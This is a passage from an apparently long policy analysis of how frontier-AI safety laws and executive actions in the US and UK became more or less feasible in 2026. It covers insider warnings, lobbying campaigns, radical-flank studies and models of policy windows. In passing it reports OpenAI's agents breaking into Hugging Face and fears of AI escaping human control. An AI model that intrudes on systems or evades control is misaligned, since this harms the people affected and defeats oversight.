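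Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, with little effect on policy. This time, people who still worked at the companies also spoke up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that senior employees were the most worried. Hours before Coxon's post, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, had asked publicly whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

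The estimates weren't new. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer was a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe. But different people were now giving such estimates, and they could point to real incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and Marks cited such break-ins in his post.

Within days, Amodei published his essay on slowing down. On 15 September, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders appeared at the same event in Washington, which Oliphant calls perhaps the strangest sight of the week (*As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, 2026).

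Officials' public comments make it hard to argue that the accord was a response to Coxon. Trump called the danger a "sick conspiracy" and said the government already had tremendous power over AI companies, Roll Call reported. When the White House unveiled the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

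The best evidence of a link is a statement by House Speaker Mike Johnson on 15 September. Johnson thought the industry's warnings were overstated, but when asked about them he announced that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. The accord followed a White House summit with technology executives two weeks later (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The warnings therefore probably affected when the meeting took place, even though Trump rejected them.

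They had less effect on its outcome. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that all the companies' commitments were voluntary. Trump described the agreement as "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. The accord's technical controls address break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but not Coxon's fear of self-improving superintelligence.

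The window for passing an AI bill in Congress had almost closed within nine days of Coxon's post. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, quote Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably also in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass a bill without a vote if nobody objected. The bill would have required only a "kill switch" controlled by the companies themselves. It had not become law by December.

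Senate Majority Leader John Thune (R-SD) and Senator Amy Klobuchar (D-MN) could move faster than most because they were building on a bill that a committee had approved in the previous Congress, but Thune still wasn't sure theirs would make any progress. It was politically possible to reach an agreement that needed only the president and six companies, but not to pass a law that needed 60 senators.

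### Testing other explanations

Growing AI capability is the strongest rival explanation, because it led to the events. By late May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good at hacking as Mythos, according to Kahn, who cites tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. If Anthropic had never built Mythos, another company's model might have alarmed officials within a few months. If so, Mythos brought the June order forward by a few months at most.

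But officials didn't react to capability alone. The White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, and did not scrutinise OpenAI's similar programme for GPT-5.5 in the same way. This could be because Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration at the time, or because it had said that Mythos was too dangerous for public release.

Lobbying explains why the June order was delayed and weakened better than it explains why Trump issued it. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg called Trump just before he cancelled the ceremony, and the order he later signed gave the government two-thirds less time to review each model. The calls may have delayed the order by only 12 days, but they probably helped to shorten the review period. Anthropic and OpenAI had favoured the original plan, so the industry was lobbying on both sides.

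Fears about AI's effect on jobs rose clearly in most repeated polls between 2025 and 2026. They may have made politicians more eager to be seen acting on AI. But nothing in the June order or the September accord concerns jobs, so these fears can't explain what the administration chose to do.

Elections better explain what happened late in the year. The accord came five weeks before the midterms, when voters were angry about data centres. Three days after the Republicans lost, the White House called off a technology panel that included Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*). If the White House was worried about looking too close to the industry, it had a reason to give the accord firm dates in December.

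The election may also explain the December bills, whose sponsors are mostly Democrats. Schiff's MONITOR Act is a partial exception, because Schiff had called for a law on independent monitors seven weeks before the election. The September warnings are a more likely cause of the decision to write that bill, though the election may have encouraged Schiff to go as far as licensing.

### How fast each stage moved

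Speed depends mostly on how many people have to agree. The table measures from the event to the earliest comparable step, in months.

| Stage | After GPT-4, March 2023 | After Mythos, April 2026 | After the warnings of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk by officeholders | 2 (Senate hearing on licensing) | 1 (Hassett's comparison with the FDA) | Under half a month |
| Bill text | 6 (one-page licensing framework), 30 (Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill) | 2 (House draft) | 1 (CLAIM Act), 3 (MONITOR Act) |
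| Executive action | 4 (voluntary commitments), 7½ (Biden's order) | 2 (June order) | Under 1 (accord), 3 (dates for it) |
| Federal statute on frontier safety | None after 44 | None after 8 | None after 3 |

By rough estimate, talk takes a few days to two months after an event, executive action takes one to eight months, and bill text takes one to six months if a proposal is ready. We can give only a lower limit for a federal statute, because none has passed. California's first frontier safety law came 30 months after GPT-4.

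Some of these figures make the process look faster than it was. Obernolte and Trahan's draft came out in the same week as the June order and ran to more than 250 pages, according to EY (2026). It followed a White House framework from March, which Trump had ordered in December 2025. If the drafting began with the December order, it took about six months instead of two. The apparent acceleration since 2023 is also partly due to earlier failures, which left legislators with text to reuse.

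After four other crises, federal statutes took from about six weeks to almost two years. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress tightened accounting rules 8 months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and passed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

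Those crises all produced laws, but not every crisis does. In December 2012, a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Four months later, a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Congress passed no major gun safety law until June 2022, a month after another school shooting. An estimate based only on crises that produced laws would have predicted a gun safety law by 2014.

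### Reversals and fading attention

Presidents both took and reversed executive action quickly. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and Trump set up a voluntary review with a similar structure 17 months after revoking it (PPC Land, 2026). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed Trump's June order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (Newsday, 2026).

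Almost as soon as the new order was issued, the export controls on Anthropic bypassed the voluntary process it called for. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, saw a "vibe shift" in which taking down Anthropic had apparently become the priority (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). Another draft order, for an organisation through which AI companies would regulate themselves, circulated inside the administration and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

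Attention faded even faster. Republican senators barely discussed AI at their policy lunch a week after Coxon's post, and few voters ranked it as their top issue on election day. But legislators who had started writing bills in September kept working on them, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a month after the election.

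## Can advocates change what is possible by asking for more?

Advocates of AI safety policy can choose what to ask for before a focusing event, though they can't control when one happens. They disagree about how much to ask for. Some seek measures that could pass now, such as published safety plans. Others demand what they think the danger requires, such as a halt to work on superintelligence, and many of them expect these demands to shift the Overton window.

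### What each side asks for, and why

The advocacy group Encode helped sponsor California's SB 1047 and, after Governor Newsom vetoed it, the much milder SB 53. Asking for less worked in that three states now have transparency laws. Illinois also included the outside audits that California had dropped, which is some evidence that a weak law makes a stronger one easier to pass.

Some moderate groups distance themselves from calls for a ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that when Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited them with taking superintelligence seriously. But he said that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". The AI Policy Institute cites its June poll to argue for a similar middle course.

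MIRI wrote in 2024 that it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, not shift it. It calls for an international halt, possibly lasting decades, because it believes nothing less will be enough. An employee explains in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that the institute doesn't "use haggling tactics", and it isn't demanding a halt in the hope of settling for licences. MIRI still expects candour to bring its ideas into the window.

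PauseAI, a campaign group active in more than 15 countries, calls in its *Theory of Change* for a global halt to frontier development until it is safe and under democratic control. The group treats this demand more as a tool for building a movement than as an end in itself. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes say the group would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged, and that it chose a pause because a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand". They also report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support, which they see as their job to supply.

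ControlAI, the group behind the British campaign for a ban, began with a milder request. From 2024 it asked politicians to sign a statement that mentioned extinction and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that staffers and MPs warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 politicians signed the statement. García Martínez advises campaigners to compromise on details but protect the parts that make a policy work.

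*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that advocates gain nothing from "appeasement", since even SB 1047 provoked so much opposition. The state laws passed since then weaken this argument, though they left out SB 1047's strongest provisions. Opponents can still call modest requests extreme, as David Sacks reportedly did when he likened voluntary reviews to licensing.

Da Rui and Fournes think the strategies need one another. They borrow four roles from the movement strategist Bill Moyer: citizens make concern respectable, reformers write policy inside institutions, rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance, and change agents organise the public. They class PauseAI as a change agent, and ControlAI and MIRI as reformers. *Explaining the Joke*, a post in favour of a pause, claims that fringe groups act as a "radical flank" that gives moderates more room to work.

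### The radical flank effect

The radical flank effect occurs when a more extreme group changes support for a moderate group in the same movement. The extreme group could make the moderates look reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested this, with 1,116 Americans reading about animal rights and 1,656 reading about climate change. Each person read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group. The researchers kept the moderate group's description the same and varied the first group's aims and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members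 either held peaceful marches or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

| First group | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

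On average, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.24 points on the first scale and 3.8 on the second. Both effects are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54 percent of the time. Radical aims had no reliable effect on support in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges activists by what they do, because a group can word its aims to suit its audience.

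This distinction matters for AI because MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI combine radical aims with peaceful tactics, as in the third row. In both experiments, support for the moderates was higher in the third row than in the first, but chance could easily explain both differences. An extreme demand alone may therefore help moderates slightly or not at all, and it clearly hurts the group that makes it. In the animal rights experiment, radical aims cut support for the first group from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop caused by radical tactics.

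The design also favoured a positive result, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. People read about the two groups within minutes of each other, and no opponent told them the groups were really the same. The experiments also measured support for an organisation, which is several steps away from a vote in Congress.

Other experiments give mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, used fake newspaper articles about a British university's catering and American fracking. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British case but only lowered support for the radicals in the American one. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more, with 178 Australian students and 511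 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics hurt the activists but did not measurably reduce support for the wider climate movement.

### Evidence from real climate protests

Real protests last for years, and most people learn about them from the news. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined how coverage of Last Generation, a group known for blocking roads, affected attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. The study used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments.

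In months when the radical climate group Last Generation got more coverage, articles became more favourable to the more moderate Fridays for Future than the moderates' own coverage would predict. Comments on left-leaning sites also became more favourable, while comments on right-leaning sites became less so. None of the gains lasted. If AI follows the same pattern, a radical flank might help moderates among people who already sympathise and hurt them among the Republicans whose votes a federal law needs.

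Just Stop Oil, a British group that disrupted traffic and sporting events, called for an end to new oil and gas licences. It stopped its disruptive protests in March 2025, saying it had won. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, found that the group drew far more press coverage than larger environmental organisations and made licences a more prominent issue, though the coverage was mostly about disruption and crime. The protests did not turn the public against climate policy. Social Change Lab had also found no loss of support for it in three surveys of about 2,000 people each, conducted just before a wave of protests in April 2022, during it, and after most of it was over. It is unclear whether Just Stop Oil won the ban, since a party that had promised to stop issuing licences won the 2024 election.

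Supporters of an AI pause often cite Extinction Rebellion, which demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025. A reply to *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* credits such demands with making the milder 2050 target mainstream. But the British government asked its climate advisers about a net-zero target in mid-October 2018, two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's public launch. The protests may have hastened the June 2019 law that set the 2050 target, but they can't have put the idea on the government's agenda.

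### Which messages about AI persuade people?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports a survey in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages about AI. In each of 15 questions, they chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Several of the researchers work for groups that campaign on AI, but the result is more believable because it is awkward for many of their allies.

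People found other messages more compelling than warnings about extinction, but the ranking doesn't show that those warnings fail. It also doesn't show that worries about jobs lead to support for frontier safety rules. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected them to political action, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

A campaign can raise both present concerns and future catastrophes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants rated messages moment by moment. The most effective argument for guardrails began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then raised future catastrophes. It worked with conservative and liberal men and women, though focus groups are too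 small to measure how well.

### ControlAI's record with politicians

ControlAI has published unusually detailed figures on its lobbying. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 British politicians had signed the campaign's statement by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Of the politicians who did not support the campaign before meeting with it, 48.5 percent went on to sign. The campaign had only about three people lobbying in Britain.

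The 48.5 percent figure is hard to interpret because politicians who think the subject is absurd are unlikely to accept a meeting. The statement also asked for less than ControlAI wants. It called on Britain to deliver "its promise" of binding regulation, so a Labour MP who signed was asking the government to keep a manifesto commitment.

ControlAI then asked for more. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, it drew up the bill to prohibit superintelligence that Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. More than 70 MPs and peers signed the letter supporting the bill, about three-quarters of the number at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. Asking in stages seems to have moved many backbenchers to a position that almost none had held publicly two years earlier. But ministers rejected the ban and still haven't introduced the regulation.

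One reason may be that companies focus on lobbying ministers, while ControlAI focuses on backbenchers. By Lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with industry or its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

Campaigners also have reasons to judge their own work generously. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says the group has "proven" that direct engagement works, but the evidence is mostly briefings, signatures and debates. Lgonza's post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. Lgonza belongs to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and discloses this conflict of interest.

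That ranking depends on when we start counting and whom we count. Lgonza counts from December 2024, which gives 7.8 signatures a month, but García Martínez says the group began asking for support in September 2024, which gives 6.3. Only about 46 of the signatories were MPs. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in a year, although it began with a sympathetic press and well-connected leaders. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law won the signatures of 412 MPs and secured the law after three and a half years.

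García Martínez says support began to spread faster once 40 or 50 politicians had signed. The recent published totals don't show this faster growth. The campaign passed 100 supporters by December 2025 and had 125 in May, so it gained at most five a month. In late July, Fortune (2026) still put the number at "more than 125". Staff may have been busy preparing for the ban by then.

Another problem is double counting. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports an open letter signed by 63 British politicians, some of whom may also be on ControlAI's list. Both groups can truthfully report the same politician's support, but they can't both take full credit for it. ControlAI's figures also suggest that briefings did more than constituents' emails. It estimates that over 10,000 emails from British supporters produced only 5 to 10 signatures, which casts doubt on PauseAI's theory that politicians mainly need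 to hear from voters.

### What an extreme demand can cost

An advocate who sounds too certain can lose the trust of people who might accept a weaker claim. In the comments on *Communications in Hard Mode*, one reader argued that saying everyone will die invites mockery, and that it would be enough to say nobody knows whether superintelligence can be made safe. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the institute gives its own view and doesn't claim to represent a consensus. Advocates can also lose trust by asking for less than they want. A lobbyist who privately wants a halt but asks only for transparency may lose a senator's trust when the senator finds out.

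Opponents can also use one group's demands against another. Berglund and colleagues report that Britain's Conservative government and right-leaning newspapers tried to tie Just Stop Oil to the Labour Party. An American candidate who supports audits could likewise face advertisements about Sanders's ban and its 20-year prison terms. Steinhauser's statement gives the Alliance for Secure AI some protection against this. Simpson and colleagues suggest that such distancing might also strengthen a positive flank effect.

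Partisan sorting, in which voters adopt their party's position on an issue, could do more lasting damage. In an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*) found that politicising AI made people less likely to mobilise. Two progressives lead the American campaign for a ban, so Republicans could come to see it as a Democratic cause. They hadn't by September, when most Republicans in the Data for Progress poll supported a ban.

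### Separating advocates from events

A British case shows how hard it is to assign credit for a policy change. In March 2026, MPs proposed amending a cyber security bill to let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment. In October the government tabled its own amendment to the same bill, with milder powers over AI security incidents. The campaign may have won part of what it asked for, but the Hugging Face break-in in July could also have prompted the government to act. The break-in is the likelier cause unless officials began drafting before it happened, in which case the campaign deserves more credit.

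*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to growing fears of AI systems escaping human control. García Martínez also acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the pace of AI progress helped the campaign. Events and advocacy can also reinforce each other, because a frightening incident may affect a politician more if they have already been briefed.

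ControlAI could measure its effect by choosing at random which politicians to approach first. If it contacted 300 of Britain's 650 MPs this year and the rest next year, both groups would see the same news in the meantime. Any large difference in their speeches, questions and votes would probably be due to the lobbying. If signatories recruited colleagues in the second group, the effect would look smaller than it was.

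Comparing countries would test the effect of advocacy on governments. ControlAI has worked in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, and plans to expand to France, Italy and Japan, the other members of the G7. News of Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in reached all seven countries at about the same time. If advocacy matters much, their parliaments should take up superintelligence in roughly the order in which ControlAI began campaigning there. The same order could also appear if ControlAI started with the most receptive parliaments.

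## How should a strategist model feasibility that changes?

A campaign usually has to decide months in advance whether to write bill text, lobby senators or recruit the public. The best choice depends on how the campaign expects feasibility to change, and four simple models of that change lead to different choices.

### Four models

Working only on policies that politicians can back today makes sense for a vote next week, but it fails over longer periods because the Overton window moves. In mid-2025, a strategist who treated the window as fixed would have ruled out any government review of new models under Trump, who ordered voluntary reviews in June 2026.

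A strategist who expects steady drift extends the recent trend. This suits slow social changes such as the tightening of drink-driving laws, but it can't predict reversals. Anyone who saw licensing decline between 2023 and mid-2025 and extended that trend would not have expected a licensing bill in 2026. Trends also give implausible results if extended too far. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 97 percent a year later.

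The stage model gives each step towards adoption a hazard rate, the chance that the step happens in the next month if it hasn't happened yet. If that rate is constant, the average wait in months is one divided by the rate. Suppose a proposal has a 20 percent chance each month of becoming a bill, and the bill then has a 0.5 percent chance each month of becoming law. The average waits are 5 months and 200 months, so drafting twice as fast would shorten the total wait by about 1 percent. A campaign that believed this model would see no reason to hurry.

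In reality, measures can skip stages, as Trump's June order did, or fall back, as every pending bill in Congress will in January. The history is also too short to estimate the hazards. Congress passed no frontier safety law in the 44 months after GPT-4, but even with a 5 percent chance of passing one each month, it would go 44 months without one about one time in ten.

In the fourth model, long calm periods are broken by short openings, when the hazard jumps for a few months and then drops back. This matches the findings of Kingdon and of Baumgartner and Jones in other fields, and it fits the bursts of executive action in 2026 better than drift does. Its main weakness is that people can explain any result afterwards by saying there was or wasn't an opening. To avoid this, a strategist has to define an opening beforehand, for example as any month in which the president or the leaders of both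 parties in the Senate publicly ask for a frontier safety law.

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to suggest one reason for such jumps. Leaders' fear of losing control of AI can grow gradually without affecting policy until it passes the threshold at which a joint pause serves their own interests. The resulting opportunity is wasted if nobody has worked out how to verify an agreement.

### What an opening is worth

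Suppose a licensing law has a 0.2 percent chance of passing in each calm month. Its chance of failing for 36 such months in a row is 0.998 to the 36th power, or 93 percent, so it has a 7 percent chance of passing in that time.

If two of those three years each include a three-month opening in which the chance is 5 percent a month, the chance of failure is 0.998³⁰ × 0.95⁶, or 69 percent. The chance of passage rises to 31 percent, and most of it comes from the six months of openings.

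If supporters have no bill text ready, the law's monthly chance during the openings might be only 1 percent, which would bring its overall chance down to 11 percent. On these numbers, having text ready raises the overall chance by almost 20 percentage points, even though it has no effect in the calm months. Supporters have to write the text before an opening, because a long bill can take about six months to draft and each opening lasts only three.

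All of these numbers are invented, so it matters how much the answer changes with them.

| Change to the example | Chance with text ready | Chance without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 11% |
| One opening instead of two | 20% | 9% |
| No openings | 7% | 7% |
| Each opening lasts one month | 16% | 8% |
| Ready text raises the monthly chance only to 2% | 17% | 11% |
| Calm months have a 0.5% chance instead of 0.2% | 37% | 19% |

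Ready text helps in every row that has an opening, by between 6 and 20 points. If the chance of getting the two openings is only one in four, it adds about 5 points on average. That is still well worth a few lawyers' time, but the case for drafting is much weaker if it uses up a small group's whole budget.

The most doubtful guess is that having text ready makes a bill five times as likely to pass, because ready text can't get a bill past someone who opposes the idea and has the power to block it. Senator John Kennedy's AI kill-switch bill was ready in September 2026, when attention to AI was at its height, but a single objection from Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, stopped it (Bolt 2026, *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*).

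Early drafting also covers questions that nobody has time to think through in a crisis. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how an international cap on training compute should end. None of the arms and environmental treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty, so negotiators would have little to copy. Finke recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation sets the conditions for raising the cap. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started building one.

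A campaign that wants to use the change of president in January 2029 should have its text finished by the autumn of 2028.

### Learning from comparable cases

Past cases can replace some of the guesswork. *The Feasibility of Climate Action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) recommends combining an "inside view", which traces who would have to do what, with an "outside view", which asks how often similar efforts have succeeded. For the outside view, it uses a "feasibility space", a chart that plots past cases by features that should affect success, such as the cost of the action and the government's capacity to carry it out. The analyst can then see where on the chart similar actions have succeeded and whether the new proposal falls in that region.

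Jewell, Cherp and colleagues earlier used this approach for pledges to phase out coal power. The countries that pledged were mostly rich, had transparent governments and used little coal. A poor country that depends on coal is far outside the region where countries have made pledges, so a scenario in which it quits coal within a decade deserves suspicion. The region can also grow, as it did when Germany, a heavy coal user, decided to phase out coal.

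For AI licensing, the closest American cases are other technologies for which Congress considered requiring government permission.

| Technology | Visible harm beforehand | Position of those affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft, 1926 | Frequent crashes | Aviation companies wanted federal rules | Licences for pilots and aircraft |
| New medicines, 1938 | Over 100 deaths from one product | Drug makers had resisted for years | Safety review, with power to block |
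| Private nuclear reactors, 1954 | None from power reactors | Companies wanted to enter a government monopoly | Licences |
| Industrial chemicals, 1976 | Widespread pollution | Chemical makers opposed approval | Advance notice, with power to block |
| Recombinant DNA research, 1977–78 | None | Many scientists opposed a law | Bills failed and funding guidelines stayed |

Full licensing passed where the industry wanted it. Where companies resisted and there had been visible harm, Congress let an agency block a product but didn't require explicit approval. Nothing passed where there was opposition and no harm.

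In December 2026, the frontier AI industry is divided, and there have been a serious break-in and lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, but no disaster on the scale of the 1937 poisonings. This situation most closely resembles that of chemicals, which suggests that a power to block models, as in the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, is more likely to pass than a requirement that models be approved, as in the MONITOR Act.

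The medicines case also supports early drafting. Sponsors introduced a drug bill in 1933, but it stalled for four years. After the poisonings, Congress added the safety review, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the law about eight months after the first deaths. Congress did not require positive approval until 1962, after another drug disaster, so a power to block products can later become a licensing requirement.

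Five hand-picked cases can't yield a probability. An opponent of licensing could point to social media and mobile apps, for which Congress has never required approval. The best protection against cherry-picking is to choose the cases before looking up how they ended, and to check whether a different reasonable set gives the same answer.

### Plans for different levels of political will

A strategist can prepare for several levels of political support for AI safety measures instead of predicting which one will occur. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, does this in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

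| Plan | Political will | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | Enough for a strong international agreement | Slower progress for perhaps ten years |
| B | The US government makes lead time for American companies a top security priority | One to three years for safety work |
| C | The leading company will use up its lead, with little government help | Two to nine months |
| D | The leading company mostly won't, but 10 to 30 employees take the risk seriously | A few percent of the company's computing power |

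This avoids the common mistake of arguing for the best policy as if the only alternative were giving up. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next model by at least six weeks is roughly Plan C on a small scale, and a legal waiting period between models would be a step towards Plan B.

The right mix of work is sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose designing an inspection system would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 points if the political will for Plan A appeared, and would otherwise achieve nothing. Spending the same money on safety staff inside companies would cut the risk by 2 points under Plans C and D, which together have an 80 percent chance. If Plan A has a 5 percent chance, the inspection system cuts risk by 1 point in expectation, and company work cuts it by 1.6. If Plan A has a 10 percent chance and the chance of Plans C and D stays the same, the inspection system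 is the better choice, with an expected cut of 2 points. Few people can tell a 5 percent chance from a 10 percent chance, which is a reason to fund some of each.

Greenblatt's categories describe the political will that exists when it is needed, but not how it develops. If support rises only for short periods, a country could move from Plan C to Plan B and back within a year. Plan A takes the longest to prepare, so work on it has to begin before the political will for it exists.

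### The opposing clock

Waiting for better politics has a downside if the measure becomes less effective in the meantime. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to restrain it. The paper starts from one possible system of restraint, in which states ban training above a certain amount of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres, and inspect one another. It then lists 15 ways, in four groups, that this system could become useless or harder to set up.

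Inspectors could lose track of the hardware. Today most AI computing power is in a few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. If chips spread through sales to small buyers, smuggling or secret military sites, inspectors won't find enough of them.

Limits on training could stop working. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor estimated at between 3 and 60 a year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 after three years at the slow rate, and less than one at the fast rate. Developers are also learning to train a model across many clusters, each of which might be too small to monitor.

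Barnett thinks restraint has to come before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of it has been deleted. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model, and its weights fit on an ordinary hard drive.

Finally, restraining AI could become politically harder. People and armies may come to depend on AI, AI companies will have more money for lobbying, and a conflict between the United States and China could end any talks about inspections.

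Barnett also rates how reversible each change is. The five that are almost impossible to undo all concern technology: better algorithms, new methods, and dangerous models that somebody has built, released or let loose. An algorithm, for example, can't be withdrawn once it is published. Three of the four that governments could readily reverse are political, since public opinion and presidents can change back.

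A measure can become more acceptable and less effective for the same reason. If an AI model shut down hospitals, licensing would gain votes. But if the model's weights were already on thousands of computers, a licence requirement would cover only later models.

Suppose a law would remove 80 percent of the danger if it passed this year, and its chance of passing is 2 percent this year, 10 percent next year and 25 percent the year after. The table shows that chance multiplied by the law's effect, first if the law loses a third of its effect for each year of delay, then if it loses two-thirds.

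| Year | Chance of passing | Expected reduction, slow loss | Expected reduction, fast loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 25% | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Waiting is worthwhile if the law loses value slowly with delay. If it loses value quickly, trying to pass it in the third year is worth less than trying in the second, even though it is two and a half times as likely to pass.

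Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a halt, and the paper gives no dates. It says that nobody knows where the points of no return are and concludes that governments should act early. That caution is reasonable, but it would justify acting early in any year, so it doesn't help a strategist choose between 2027 and 2029. Measures may also lose effect more slowly for the most advanced models. If each new generation needs a bigger data centre than the last, inspectors could still find the places where those models are trained, even as it becomes cheap to match last year's models. Some measures, such as liability and company reports on safety, hardly depend on tracking chips, and Barnett accepts that the analysis is less relevant to them.

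The paper's recommendations are useful even to people who doubt its urgency, because they are much milder than a halt. Governments could require new chips to report their location, steer small buyers towards renting computing power, fund research on monitoring chips, make developers report dangerous capabilities, and share information with China. These steps would leave companies free to develop AI while keeping a later limit possible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, likewise warned that the chance to set up effective rules might not last.

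### How well have forecasters done?

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, provide forecasts with numbers and dates. The best test of these forecasts is California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. On about 20 September 2024, nine days before Governor Newsom's decision, traders in a play-money Manifold market, *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, put the chance of a veto at 77 percent. Three days earlier, Newsom had said he was undecided, according to *California's AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024).

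Earlier, the market had put the chance of a veto close to 50 percent, and some observers thought that was too high. The forum post *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* pointed out that California governors veto only about 15 percent of bills. Commenters replied that this bill was unusual, partly because Nancy Pelosi had attacked it. One put the chance at 80 percent and another at 60.

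A standard way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Probability | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
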